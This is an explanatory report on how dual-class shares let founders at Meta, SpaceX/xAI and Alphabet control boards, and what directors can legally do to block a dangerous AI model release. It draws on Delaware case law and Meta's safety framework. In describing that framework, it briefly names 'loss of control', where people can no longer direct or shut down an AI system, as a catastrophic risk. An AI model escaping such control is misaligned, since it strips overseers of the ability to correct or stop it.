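# Founder voting control and board oversight of AI safety decisions at Meta, xAI and Alphabet

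## How can a founder with few shares control a company's board?

A corporation's shareholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the company's managers. At most large listed companies, no single person has enough shares to decide that election. But at Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent) and SpaceX (the rocket company that now owns the AI developer xAI), one or two founders hold most of the votes while owning a much smaller part of the company. All three companies build advanced AI models. If one of those models could help somebody carry out a serious attack, the legal authority to withhold it belongs to a board that the founders can elect and replace.

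A controlling founder holds more than half of the votes, alone or with a co-founder. The other owners are outside shareholders. Voting power is the share of all votes that a person can cast, which can differ widely from the share of the company they own.

### What a board does and who chooses it

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages a company's business or directs those who do, unless the company's charter (its founding document, formally the certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. Directors typically meet a handful of times a year and leave daily business to the officers, but they usually choose the chief executive, approve very large deals and oversee major risks themselves. A board acts by majority vote at a meeting, so a lone director who objects to a decision can argue against it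 or resign but cannot block it.

Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it, a candidate needs only a plurality, meaning more votes than any rival for the seat. The Michigan sociologist Davis (2026) points out in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?* that the sitting board nominates the candidates, who almost always run unopposed. Outsiders occasionally win. Davis recalls that in 2021 a tiny investment firm, Engine No. 1, nominated its own candidates for Exxon's board because it thought the company was too slow to adapt to climate risk. Three of them won seats because the giant index-fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street voted for them.

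Shareholders can also dismiss directors between elections. By default the holders of a majority of the shares may remove one director or the whole board, and they need not give a reason. Delaware law has three exceptions:

- Some companies stagger their boards, so that only a third or a half of the directors face election each year. Shareholders there can remove a director only for cause (roughly, serious misconduct), unless the charter relaxes the rule.
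- Under cumulative voting, which lets shareholders pile all their votes on one candidate, a large enough minority can protect a director it could have elected.
- Where the charter gives one class of shares its own seats on the board, only that class can remove those directors without cause.

Delaware lets a company's charter give some shares more votes than others, and the Delaware Code then counts a "majority of shares" as a majority of votes. A founder with a tenth of the shares can therefore hold most of the votes and choose the board. If each share carried one vote, that power would go to whoever owned most of the shares.

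### Ten votes for one share

A company with dual-class shares sells the public one kind of share, normally with one vote, and reserves another kind, normally with ten votes, for founders and other insiders. Both kinds usually carry the same claim on profits. Companies often call the public's shares Class A and the insiders' shares Class B, as Meta and SpaceX do. Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) reports that supporters of dual-class shares want to shield founders who take a long view from the market's short-term pressure, while critics hold that one share should mean one vote because anything else weakens accountability.

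The arithmetic is short. Let *b* be the fraction of all the company's shares that carry ten votes, and suppose that one founder owns every one of them. For each share in the company, the founder's votes come to 10*b*. The remaining fraction, 1 − *b*, carries one vote each. The founder's voting power is therefore

10*b* / (10*b* + 1 − *b*) = 10*b* / (1 + 9*b*)

The founder has exactly half the votes when 20*b* = 1 + 9*b*, which gives *b* = 1/11, or about 9.1%. Any larger *b* gives the founder a majority.

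In a hypothetical company with 100 shares, the founder holds 10 shares with ten votes each and the public holds 90 with one vote each. The founder owns a tenth of the company but has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%. If the founder held 9 shares and the public 91, the public would outvote the founder 91 to 90.

| Founder's ten-vote shares, out of 100 | Founder's votes | Public's votes | Founder's voting power |
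|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 95 | 34.5% |
| 9 | 90 | 91 | 49.7% |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 52.6% |
| 13 | 130 | 87 | 59.9% |
| 20 | 200 | 80 | 71.4% |
| 30 | 300 | 70 | 81.1% |

Ten-vote shares carry a slightly larger portion of the vote at actual meetings, because some public shareholders don't vote. At Meta's May 2026 meeting, they made up 16% of the shares present and, by the formula, 66% of the votes present (Meta, 2026).

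Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, reach the same 9.1% in an example with 1,000 shares. If each high-vote share carries *k* votes, a founder needs just over 1/(*k* + 1) of the company's shares for a majority of the votes, which is a third with two votes per share and a fifth with four. (The paper gives 18.2% for five votes, which looks like a mistake, since the formula gives a sixth, or 16.7%.) American exchanges don't limit the number of votes per share. Lyft and Pinterest went public with twenty votes per founder share, and at that ratio a stake of 4.8% is enough.

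A founder with more than half the votes is certain to have control. A smaller share can be enough, because many small shareholders do not vote and the rest rarely agree. A guest on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance put effective control at around 30% of the shares in a company with a single class. In the invented company, a founder would need only 5 ten-vote shares to reach 30% of the votes.

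The gap between votes and ownership affects how a founder weighs decisions. Bebchuk and Kastiel compare three kinds of company. In a company with no controlling shareholder, bad managers risk losing their jobs to a takeover or a shareholder revolt. An owner with most of the shares faces no such threat but bears most of the loss from any mistake. A founder who controls the vote with 10 of 100 shares can also keep the job, but bears only ten cents of each dollar the company loses.

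### How founders keep control as the company grows

Ten-vote shares alone do not guarantee permanent control. Growing companies issue new shares to raise money or pay staff, and each new ordinary share reduces the founder's share of the votes. If the invented company issues 20 more ordinary shares, the other shareholders will have 110 votes to the founder's 100, and the founder will lose the majority.

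One remedy is to issue shares with no votes. If those 20 new shares had carried none, the founder would still have 100 votes against 90. Alphabet has a non-voting class beside its one-vote and ten-vote shares, and Facebook (now Meta) tried to add one in 2016. According to Bebchuk and Kastiel, Mark Zuckerberg needed to keep at least 12.8% of the company to hold his majority of votes, and the plan would have cut that minimum to about 4%. The 12.8% is higher than the formula's 9.1%, as expected if other people also hold ten-vote shares. The plan passed because of Zuckerberg's own votes, but the company dropped it in September 2017 while facing a shareholder lawsuit.

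A founder's share of the vote can also rise when other holders of ten-vote shares sell, because those shares commonly turn into one-vote shares when sold. Suppose the invented company began with two founders, each with 10 ten-vote shares, and 80 ordinary shares in public hands. Each founder has 100 of the 280 votes, or 35.7%. If one founder sells all 10 shares, they become ordinary shares, the total falls to 190 votes, and the other founder's share of the vote rises to 52.6% without buying anything.

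Some charters grant control directly, rather than through the number of votes each share carries. The Ford family has 40% of the votes at Ford Motor Company however few shares it keeps, and it owned 1.78% of the company in early 2015. The family behind the *New York Times* elects 70% of that company's directors with less than 11% of its capital. Under a related clause in SpaceX's charter, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Elon Musk from his posts, and Musk owns most of the Class B shares.

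These devices are common. Bebchuk and Kastiel read the governance documents of 122 dual-class companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, whose controllers had a secure hold on power in 2017. Of these companies, 43% gave one class of shares ten times the votes of another, 8% used a higher ratio, 19% had non-voting shares and 25% had written control into the charter. Over 80% of the controllers could have reduced their stake to less than a tenth of the company and kept control. The data are nine years old and leave out financial companies, but the mechanisms have not changed since.

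The usual proposal for ending such an arrangement is a sunset clause, which converts the high-vote shares into ordinary ones when some condition is met, often a date such as the tenth anniversary of the stock-market listing. The argument for a date is that a founder's special skill matters most when a company is young. Reuters cites some support for this from researchers at the European Corporate Governance Institute, who found that dual-class companies start out with a higher valuation than their peers but trade at a discount roughly seven to nine years after listing. Reuters also cites a 2024 study in which dual-class companies outperformed single-class ones over five and ten years, so the evidence is mixed.

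Other sunset clauses depend on how much the founder still owns, and these can have little effect. When the games company Zynga listed, its founder Mark Pincus had shares with seventy votes each. The clause would end the extra votes once the high-vote shares fell below 10% of all votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel, who called the clause a fig leaf, calculated that Pincus could sell down to 0.15% of the company before losing the extra votes.

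Adding a sunset clause later is hard because the founder has the votes to defeat it. A shareholder proposal reproduced in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* asks Meta's board to phase out the extra votes within seven years or another period the board can justify. Such proposals are generally advisory even when they pass. In 2026, Meta's board recommended voting against a proposal on the dual-class structure, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term.

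### Removing directors without a meeting

A majority holder who falls out with the board could wait for the next annual meeting. The holder may not be able to call a special meeting sooner, because under Delaware law only the board, or people named in the charter or bylaws, can call one.

Unless the charter forbids it, shareholders can do anything by written consent that they could do at a meeting, without waiting for one. The signers must hold as many votes as the action would need if every share were present and voting. They have 60 days from the delivery of the first signature to collect the rest. They don't have to give the other shareholders advance notice, but must notify them promptly afterwards. The founder of the invented company could sign alone and dismiss every director who isn't protected by a staggered board or a similar rule.

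Shareholders can also elect successors by written consent instead of at an annual meeting. Unless all shareholders sign, every seat that would be up for election must be vacant and the consent must fill them all. A founder who has just removed the entire board can meet this condition by filling every seat. A board may therefore be able to hold out against a controlling founder for months if the charter prohibits written consent, but perhaps for only a day if the charter permits it.

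### What "independent" leaves out

Stock exchanges add their own rules to state law. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both require most directors of a listed company to be independent, according to Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a law firm's guide that compares the two sets of rules. Both exchanges exempt controlled companies, in which a single person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company may have a minority of independent directors and does not need independent committees for pay and nominations. It must still have an independent audit committee, and its independent or non-management directors must still meet regularly without managers present.

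The exemption is optional, and a founder can lose little by giving it up. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sends shareholders before they vote, lists all twelve nominees except Zuckerberg as independent and describes a pay and nominations committee made up only of independent directors.

The term "independent director" has a narrower meaning than it suggests. The New York Stock Exchange requires the board to determine that a director has no "material relationship" with the company. Nasdaq requires the board to consider whether any relationship would interfere with the director's judgement. Both exchanges also automatically rule out certain people, including anyone who worked for the company in the last three years or who received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve-month stretch of that period, other than for serving as a director. Owning a lot of stock does not disqualify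 anyone. The New York exchange explains that its concern is "independence from management".

None of these tests covers who put the director on the board. Suppose the founder of the invented company invites an old friend to join the board. The friend runs an unrelated business, has never worked for the company and sells it nothing. The other directors, whom the founder also elected, find the friend independent, and the founder's 100 votes decide the election. If the friend later votes to block something the founder wants, the founder can use the same 100 votes to remove the friend. The board may consider a close friendship when it judges independence, and the friend may well stand up to the founder, but the rules do not protect the friend from removal.

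### Safety frameworks and the board

AI safety decisions mostly begin well below the board. A safety framework is an AI developer's published rules for testing its most capable models and deciding whether to keep developing or release them. A typical framework names the dangers the company takes most seriously, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and sets the level of capability at which each becomes unacceptable without safeguards. It describes the tests staff run to check whether a model has reached that level, the safeguards then required, and the executive or committee that makes the final decision. The company generally writes the framework itself and can amend it. A reversal right is a clause in the framework that lets the board overturn management's decision on a model.

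Where the founder is also chief executive, directors who overturned the chief executive's decision would be opposing someone who can remove them. This is the case at Meta and SpaceX. In a risk disclosure quoted by ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, Meta warns buyers of Class A shares that its founder, chairman and chief executive controls most of the votes. At Alphabet, the two founders hold the votes and somebody else runs the company. The Alphabet figure in the table dates from the company's stock-market listing, when it was still called Google.

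| Company | Who holds the votes | Roughly what share | Also chief executive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% of the votes on about 13% of the economic interest, by the pension investor Railpen's count | Yes, and chair of the board |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk | Most of the ten-vote Class B shares, enough to choose the board on Davis's account | Yes, and chair of the board |
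| Alphabet (owner of Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | A majority at the 2004 listing, according to Davis | No; Page gave up the post in 2019 |

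## What can directors do against a shareholder who can remove them?

The directors of a Delaware company have the legal authority to keep a dangerous product off the market. They can order the chief executive to withhold it, and they can usually replace a chief executive who refuses. But a controlling founder can then replace the directors. Courts sometimes step in, but mostly after the event and when the founder has cheated the company.

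### Who acts last

A hypothetical company has twelve directors and a founder who is chief executive, sits on the board and holds 60% of the shareholder votes. Safety staff report that a new AI model would help somebody make a pathogen. The founder wants to release it anyway.

The board can stop the release quickly, with as few as four votes. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code, seven of the twelve directors make a quorum and a majority of those present decides. The directors can also give the matter to a committee that excludes the founder. The committee can use nearly all the board's powers, though it can't change the bylaws (the company's internal rules, which rank below the charter). The board can normally dismiss the founder as chief executive too, unless the charter withholds that power, as SpaceX's does for Musk's posts. But only shareholders can remove the founder, or any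 other director, from the board. The Court of Chancery, the Delaware court that hears most disputes inside companies, repeated this rule in a 2010 case cited in Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*.

The founder can respond by electing a new board, through written consent if the charter permits it and otherwise at the next annual meeting. An ordinary board resolution does not bind the next board, so the new directors can cancel the old board's order and reappoint the founder as chief executive. The old board's order therefore only delays the founder.

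Directors have tried to protect themselves with clauses that allow removal only for cause. The board of the oil company VAALCO Energy relied on such a clause in 2015 and announced that it would treat removal without cause as void. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster struck the clause down because Delaware law allows it only where the company has a staggered board or cumulative voting, as Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For-Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016) reports. A board also can't stagger its own terms once a dispute begins, because that requires a charter provision, an original bylaw or a bylaw that the shareholders adopt, and the founder has the votes to refuse.

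The remaining option is to dilute the founder's votes. If the charter has left enough voting shares available, the directors could in principle issue so many to other people that the founder loses the majority. Delaware judges have heard two well-known disputes of this general kind. The controller lost one and came out ahead in the other.

### Hollinger: a controller who broke his word

Hollinger International owned the *Chicago Sun-Times*, the *Daily Telegraph* and the *Jerusalem Post*. Conrad Black, its chairman and chief executive, had a personal economic stake of about 15% but controlled 72.8% of the votes through a chain of holding companies. He had hand-picked most of the outside directors, who included Henry Kissinger.

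In 2003 a large shareholder demanded an inquiry into more than $70 million that the company had paid Black and other executives, supposedly in return for promises not to compete with it. A committee of directors found no evidence that the board had approved any such agreements. In November Black signed a contract with the company in which he agreed to resign as chief executive, repay the money and, as chairman, lead a search for the best deal for all shareholders, such as a sale of the company or some of its newspapers. He then negotiated, without telling the board, to sell his own holding company, and with it control of Hollinger, to the British brothers David and Frederick Barclay.

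The directors considered a rights plan, or "poison pill", which gives the other shareholders rights to new shares on terms that shrink a buyer's stake once it passes a set level (here just under 20%). Black threatened to remove the whole board if it adopted one. On 17 January 2004 the board's executive committee dismissed him as chairman, partly because he had refused to answer questions from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of listed companies. Three days later the board formed a committee of every director except Black, his wife and one ally. Black then used written consent to change the bylaws so that important decisions needed every director's approval, and to abolish the new committee. The committee met anyway and adopted the plan, on condition that a court approve it.

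Vice Chancellor Leo Strine of the Delaware Court of Chancery sided with the directors a month later in *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004). He found that the new bylaws complied with the statute, since shareholders have wide power to regulate how a board makes decisions. But he struck them down because Black had used them to complete a breach of contract and of his duty of loyalty. Strine also blocked the sale to the Barclays and let the rights plan stand until the company completed its own search for a deal. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed these rulings in *Black, et al. v. Hollinger, et al* (2005), along with money judgments of about $8.7 million against Black and $21.2 million against him and his holding company jointly. But the justices limited their approval of the rights plan to the "rather extreme" circumstances of the case.

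Those circumstances would be hard to match in a dispute about AI safety. Black had broken a signed contract and diverted a business opportunity to himself, and a founder who releases a model over the board's objections may have done neither. The rights plan also threatened only to dilute a buyer's stake, and it left Black's existing votes alone. Strine pointed out that Black could have dismissed the entire board by written consent in November 2003, and that the holding company could still elect a new board after the ruling.

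Black's reasons for not removing the directors came largely from outside the boardroom. Strine wrote that when Black settled in November, he knew he faced "serious personal repercussions" if he removed them. By the time of the rights plan, the company had also accepted an order, at the SEC's insistence, under which any change of board would have consequences, including the appointment of a special monitor. I think the SEC deserves a good part of the credit for the directors' survival.

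### CBS: the controller moves first

The directors of the broadcaster CBS challenged their controlling shareholder's voting power directly. National Amusements, the Redstone family's holding company, had about 79.6% of the votes at CBS with a 10.3% economic stake, and it had similar control of the media company Viacom. Shari Redstone, who controlled National Amusements, wanted CBS and Viacom to merge. On 13 May 2018, a committee of five independent CBS directors concluded that the merger would be bad for every shareholder except National Amusements.

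The committee feared that Redstone would now replace them, so as a defence it proposed that CBS pay a dividend in voting shares to all its shareholders, including holders of its non-voting stock. The dividend would leave everyone's economic stake unchanged but cut National Amusements' share of the votes from roughly 80% to 17%. It would take effect only if the Delaware courts approved it. The directors sued on Monday and asked for an order to stop Redstone from interfering before the board voted on Thursday.

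About an hour before the hearing, National Amusements told the court that it had changed CBS's bylaws by written consent. A dividend now needed the approval of 90% of the directors at two meetings at least twenty business days apart. Three of the fourteen directors were National Amusements' own, so the other eleven, 79% of the board, could not approve a dividend on their own.

In *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al* (2018), Chancellor Andre Bouchard of the Delaware Court of Chancery refused the order. He accepted that the directors had an arguable case that Redstone had breached her duties as controller, but he thought the court could later set aside an unfair bylaw, reverse an improper removal or provide a remedy for an unfair merger. Earlier cases also recognised a controller's right to act first to protect its control. He acknowledged that this right was in tension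 with other rulings, which suggest that a board may dilute a controller who is about to breach those duties. He asked how a board could ever do so if the controller is entitled to notice, but he had no time to settle the question.

A few hours later, every director unaffiliated with National Amusements voted for the dividend, but it failed because the vote fell short of the required 90% (Associated Press, 2018). Kotler and McDonald, whose law firm represented National Amusements, conclude in *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part IV* (2018) that Delaware judges will restrain a controller in advance only in truly extraordinary circumstances, and will otherwise let the controller act and review its actions afterwards.

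That review never came, because the two sides settled in September 2018. CBS (2018) announced that its board had cancelled the dividend. Five independent directors and one affiliated with National Amusements left, according to TheWrap's *CBS Board Shakeup*, and Redstone helped to pick the new ones, according to Axios' *CBS readies for a new era without Les Moonves* (2018). The directors won a promise from National Amusements not to propose the merger again for two years, though the independent directors of either company could still propose one. CBS and Viacom merged in 2019. CBS shareholders who sued over the deal later settled for $167.5 million, according to their lawyers in Kessler Topaz's *KTMC Resolves Unfair CBS/Viacom Merger Litigation for $167.5 Million*. Viacom shareholders settled for $122.5 million, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Paramount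 Global Settles CBS* (2023).

Bouchard's reasoning depended on a court being able to put things right afterwards. That is plausible for a merger, where the injury is mostly financial, but much less so for a model that anybody can download or one that has already helped with an attack. A board could argue that such a release is the truly extraordinary case in which a judge should restrain the founder beforehand. The argument would be novel, and the directors would still have to show that the founder was breaching a duty to the company, not just disagreeing with them about risk.

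A 2024 Delaware Chancery ruling, *In re Sears Hometown*, helps directors a little. The court held that a controller who uses votes to change how a company is run must not harm it knowingly or through gross negligence. Eddie Lampert, the controller in that case, had removed directors and changed the bylaws to prevent a liquidation he believed would destroy value. The court found that he acted in good faith and that the intervention was justified. A founder who overrides directors out of a sincere belief that a model is safe could hope for the same treatment.

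### Suing directors who ignored a warning

If directors do nothing about the staff's warning, perhaps to keep their seats, shareholders can sue them for failing to monitor the company. The claim takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 Chancery case about a health-care company that had paid roughly $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention.

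In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) the Delaware Supreme Court gave shareholders two ways to prove a breach. They can show that the directors made no effort to create a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Either way the shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, so even gross carelessness is not enough. Most large companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Delaware law does not let a charter excuse bad faith.

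Shareholders lost nearly all these cases at an early stage until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The ice-cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received positive tests for the bacterium for years, but the board had no food-safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to report such results, and its minutes recorded no regular discussion of food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream and that a board with no system for overseeing it could have acted in bad faith. Two years later, a Chancery judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors, who according to the complaint had treated the first crash of a 737 MAX as a public-relations problem.

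Model safety is a fair candidate for "mission critical" at a company whose main business is AI, and a weaker one at a company that mostly sells advertising. A suit would be strongest if the head of safety had told the board in writing that a model had reached the company's own danger level, and the minutes showed that the directors read the memo and moved on to the next item. If the directors asked questions, heard management's rebuttal and sided with management, the suit would probably fail even if they judged badly. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, or from experts chosen with reasonable care.

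A second obstacle is that the successful cases have mostly involved companies that broke a law or flouted safety regulation. After Russian hackers compromised SolarWinds' software, shareholders sued, alleging that the responsible committee had not reported to the board on cybersecurity for more than two years. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the claim in 2022. He saw weak oversight but no bad faith, and he stressed that the hackers had committed the crime and the company had broken no law. A case about an attacker misusing a lawfully released AI model would look rather similar. If a statute requires developers to follow their published safety frameworks, as one that California passed in 2025 does, a developer's breach of its framework could supply the missing violation.

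Procedural rules further reduce the number of claims. The claims belong to the company, which receives any damages. Before suing on its behalf, a shareholder must usually persuade a judge that at least half of the current directors couldn't decide impartially whether the company should sue. Shareholders have brought such claims against Meta's directors over privacy. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas law lets companies restrict these suits more tightly.

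### Whose losses count

The *Marchand* suit was about investors' losses, and the families of the people who died had to bring their own claims against Blue Bell under ordinary injury law. Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders, so a member of the public harmed by an AI model can't sue them for poor oversight.

The interests of shareholders and the public usually align, because a company that causes a disaster will lose money and customers. They can conflict when the possible damage exceeds the company's value. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could earn $10 billion by releasing a model, with a 0.5% chance that the release leads to an attack that does $5 trillion of damage. Shareholders can lose no more than the company's value, so their expected loss is at most $5 billion and the release is profitable for them. The expected damage to everyone is $25 billion.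 Many of the shareholders would bear part of that through their other investments, but in 2024 a shareholder lost a suit against Meta's directors in which he argued that boards must take this into account. Vice Chancellor Laster held that directors must look after the value of their own company.

Directors can still be cautious, because Delaware judges defer to business decisions that informed directors make in good faith and without a personal interest. The risk of ruining the company is a valid business reason to hold a model back. In the example, the directors could reject the release because they distrusted the 0.5% figure. A suit over the lost $10 billion would almost certainly fail, but the founder could still dismiss the directors.

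### What Delaware changed in 2025

Until recently, the strictest standard Delaware courts applied to controllers was "entire fairness" review. If a controller stood on both sides of a deal, the defendants generally had to prove that the price and the process were fair. The court applied this standard in the Viacom shareholders' suit. A 2024 decision, *In re Match Group*, widened its use, according to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026). In March 2025, amid fears that companies would move their legal homes elsewhere, the state enacted Senate Bill 21 (SB 21).

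Under the amended law, a deal between a company and its controller is safe from fiduciary suits if it meets any one of three conditions:

- A committee of at least two disinterested directors, with the power to negotiate and to say no, approves the deal in good faith and without gross negligence.
- The deal is conditional on a vote of the disinterested shareholders, and a majority of the votes they cast are in favour.
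- The deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

A deal that takes the company private needs both the committee and the vote, unless it is fair.

The bill also made it harder to challenge the directors on such a committee. If the board of a listed company has found a director independent of both the company and the controller under the stock exchange's tests, judges must presume that the director is disinterested. Only "substantial and particularized facts" can defeat the presumption, and nomination or election by the controller is not enough by itself. The presumption would apply to the founder's old friend from the previous section if the board found no disqualifying tie.

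Thomas Rutledge, a Clearway Energy shareholder, challenged the constitutionality of SB 21 in a suit over the company's $117 million purchase from its controller. He argued that the bill took away the Court of Chancery's traditional powers and wiped out existing claims, because it applies to earlier deals unless a suit was pending by 17 February 2025 (Mondaq, *SB 21 Survives*). The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on 27 February 2026. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to send deals with controllers through an informed committee or shareholder vote.

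The safe harbours usually don't apply to a decision to release an AI model, because they cover deals with the controller and deals that give the controller a benefit the other shareholders don't get. A product launch normally benefits every share equally, so a *Caremark* claim over a reckless launch falls outside them. They would matter if a founder moved models, chips or staff between the company and another of his businesses. Under the amendments, judges can still block devices meant to prevent a change of control or of the board, so rights plans should remain open to challenge.

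Two other changes bear more directly on safety. Controllers no longer owe damages for breaching the duty of care, so the gross-negligence half of the *Sears* rule is much less of a threat to them. The bill also narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, which Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026) describes as a limit on vexatious demands. Shareholders can normally still get board minutes and the papers that went to the board, the kind of material the *Marchand* plaintiff relied on, but emails will be much harder to get. If the safety team emailed a warning to an executive who never passed it on, the minutes may show only that nobody raised it with the board.

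### Resigning and speaking publicly

A director who has lost the argument can still resign. The Delaware Code lets directors resign at any time by written notice, and the notice can make the resignation take effect when a specified event happens. A director could therefore tell the board that they will resign on the day a model is released without the safeguards they want, and negotiate until then. The threat is stronger if several directors make it together. A founder who lost every independent director at once would have to recruit new ones quickly and publicly to refill the audit committee that the stock exchange requires.

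A director of a listed company can also force disclosure by resigning over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices. SEC rules then give the company four business days to report the departure and describe the disagreement, and the company must publish any letter the director sent about it. This is probably the most useful thing a lone director can do, since it informs regulators, customers and staff of the dispute, and the founder can't use voting control to reverse the disclosure.

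Directors who speak out in other ways have to be more careful, because they owe the company confidentiality. A director who published internal test results would risk a lawsuit. Reporting evidence of lawbreaking to a regulator is safer, but a dangerous release may not be illegal. A director who resigns gives up a vote, access to the safety reports and the chance to object next time, and lets the founder choose a replacement.

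## Who decides on dangerous models at Meta, and can its board overrule them?

At Meta, the Chief AI Officer decides whether a dangerous model is safe enough to release. The company's published safety framework gives the board no part in that decision. Delaware law still lets the directors overrule any executive, but Mark Zuckerberg holds enough votes to replace them all.

### Why Zuckerberg can't lose a vote

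In April 2026 Meta had 2,196.0 million Class A shares and 342.4 million ten-vote Class B shares, according to Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026). Zuckerberg controlled 99.8% of the Class B shares, mostly through holding companies. That gave him 60.8% of the votes with about 13.5% of the shares.

A shareholder proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against. Zuckerberg's shares carry 3,419 million votes and all other shares carry 2,201 million, so he would win even if every other shareholder voted against him. His lead was larger at the annual meeting on 27 May 2026, where 342.3 million Class B and 1,758.0 million Class A shares were present, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The Class B shares had 3,423 million of the 5,181 million votes present.

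If nothing else changed, Zuckerberg could convert and sell about 110 million shares, nearly a third of his holding, before he fell to half the votes. If he sold nothing, Meta could issue about 1.2 billion new Class A shares, more than half the current number, before he lost his majority.

Meta doesn't publish results by share class, but subtraction gives a good estimate of how outside shareholders voted. On every shareholder proposal in 2026, the "for" and "abstain" totals were too small to include Zuckerberg's votes, so unless he split them, he voted against. On the proposal to give every share one vote, 3,647.7 million votes were against. Subtracting the 3,423.1 million Class B votes leaves 224.6 million Class A votes against and 1,312.7 million for, so about 85% of Class A votes backed the proposal. The other estimates in the table use the same method. The percentages leave out abstentions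 and about 213 million shares whose owners gave their brokers no instructions.

| Proposal at the May 2026 meeting | Support among all votes | Estimated support among Class A votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold an advisory vote on executive pay every year | 27% | 88% |
| Give every share one vote | 26% | 85% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20% | 65% |
| Report on the use of outside data in AI | 10% | 33% |
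| Assess how AI chatbots handle personal data | 7% | 21% |

Outside shareholders want more say over the company, but they gave much less support to the two AI proposals, perhaps because Meta's board replied that it already oversees both subjects through a committee. None of the ten proposals on the ballot was about models that could help somebody build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, so the results give little indication of whether these shareholders would support stricter rules on releasing models.

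The outside shareholders can't block a director either, because Meta elects directors by plurality and a withheld vote has no effect on the outcome. They withheld about 56% of their votes from John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, and he kept his seat. His attendance may explain part of the opposition. He attended at least 70% of his board and committee meetings in 2025, while most of his colleagues attended at least 75%.

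All of Meta's directors face election every year while the Class B shares hold most of the votes. If the Class B shares lose that majority, the board will automatically split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, and only the board will be able to fill empty seats. According to Meta's annual reports, shareholders will also lose the right to act by written consent at that point. Directors would thus gain protection from sudden removal by outside shareholders, but only after Zuckerberg had lost control.

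### Who approves a model

Meta announced what appears to be the current version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The framework covers three kinds of catastrophe: chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down.

For each kind, staff and outside experts write threat scenarios. In one, a small group with little skill manages the complicated laboratory work behind a known weapon. Staff then test the model, typically before adding safeguards, to see whether it would "substantially contribute" to any scenario. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk use the results to assign one of three risk levels:

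- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially contribute to any scenario. Meta can release it without special safeguards against these threats.
- **High:** releasing the model could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta releases it only after safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical:** continuing to develop the model could itself contribute to a scenario, or the release would make an attack possible that nothing else could and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned form of release. Meta goes on developing the model only if the catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

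After adding safeguards, staff assess the remaining risk. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk then asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the release. A later passage on accountability makes every release subject to the Chief AI Officer's approval, though the wording of this step suggests that either of them can approve a model alone. The Director works under the Chief AI Officer's supervision, and the framework has no procedure for a disagreement between them. The Chief AI Officer could presumably release a model over the Director's objection.

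Alexandr Wang was Meta's Chief AI Officer in July 2026, according to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026). He was leading Meta's push to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He knows the models well, which is a good reason to involve him, but he also has a stake in releasing them. The board has less routine control over him than over Meta's executive officers, whom it designates and whose pay a board committee approves. Meta named six executive officers besides Zuckerberg in April 2026, and the Chief AI Officer wasn't among them.

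Meta mentions the board once in the framework's governance section, writing that it "provides oversight of the company's product and regulatory compliance". Management doesn't have to tell the directors when a model reaches the high or critical level. The directors don't vote on release decisions and have no right to reverse them.

Overseeing compliance is narrower than deciding whether a model is safe. Suppose the Chief AI Officer approved a model because he thought its safeguards would stop people from getting help with a pathogen. If staff had run the required tests and filed the required reports, a compliance review might find nothing wrong, even if the safeguards were easy to bypass.

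The governance section doesn't mention the chief executive either, but that doesn't exclude Zuckerberg from these decisions. The Chief AI Officer works for the company Zuckerberg runs, and Zuckerberg has spoken publicly about Meta delaying one of its Muse models over safety. Nothing in the section protects an officer who refuses a release the chief executive wants.

### How a warning would reach the directors

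Meta says it is working on a procedure for employees to report a breach of the framework or a serious danger to the public. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and Meta promises to protect those who report in good faith from retaliation. Reports will go to an internal compliance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so a complaint that the Chief AI Officer had broken the rules would also go to him. The compliance team might pass the complaint on to the board, but the framework doesn't require it to.

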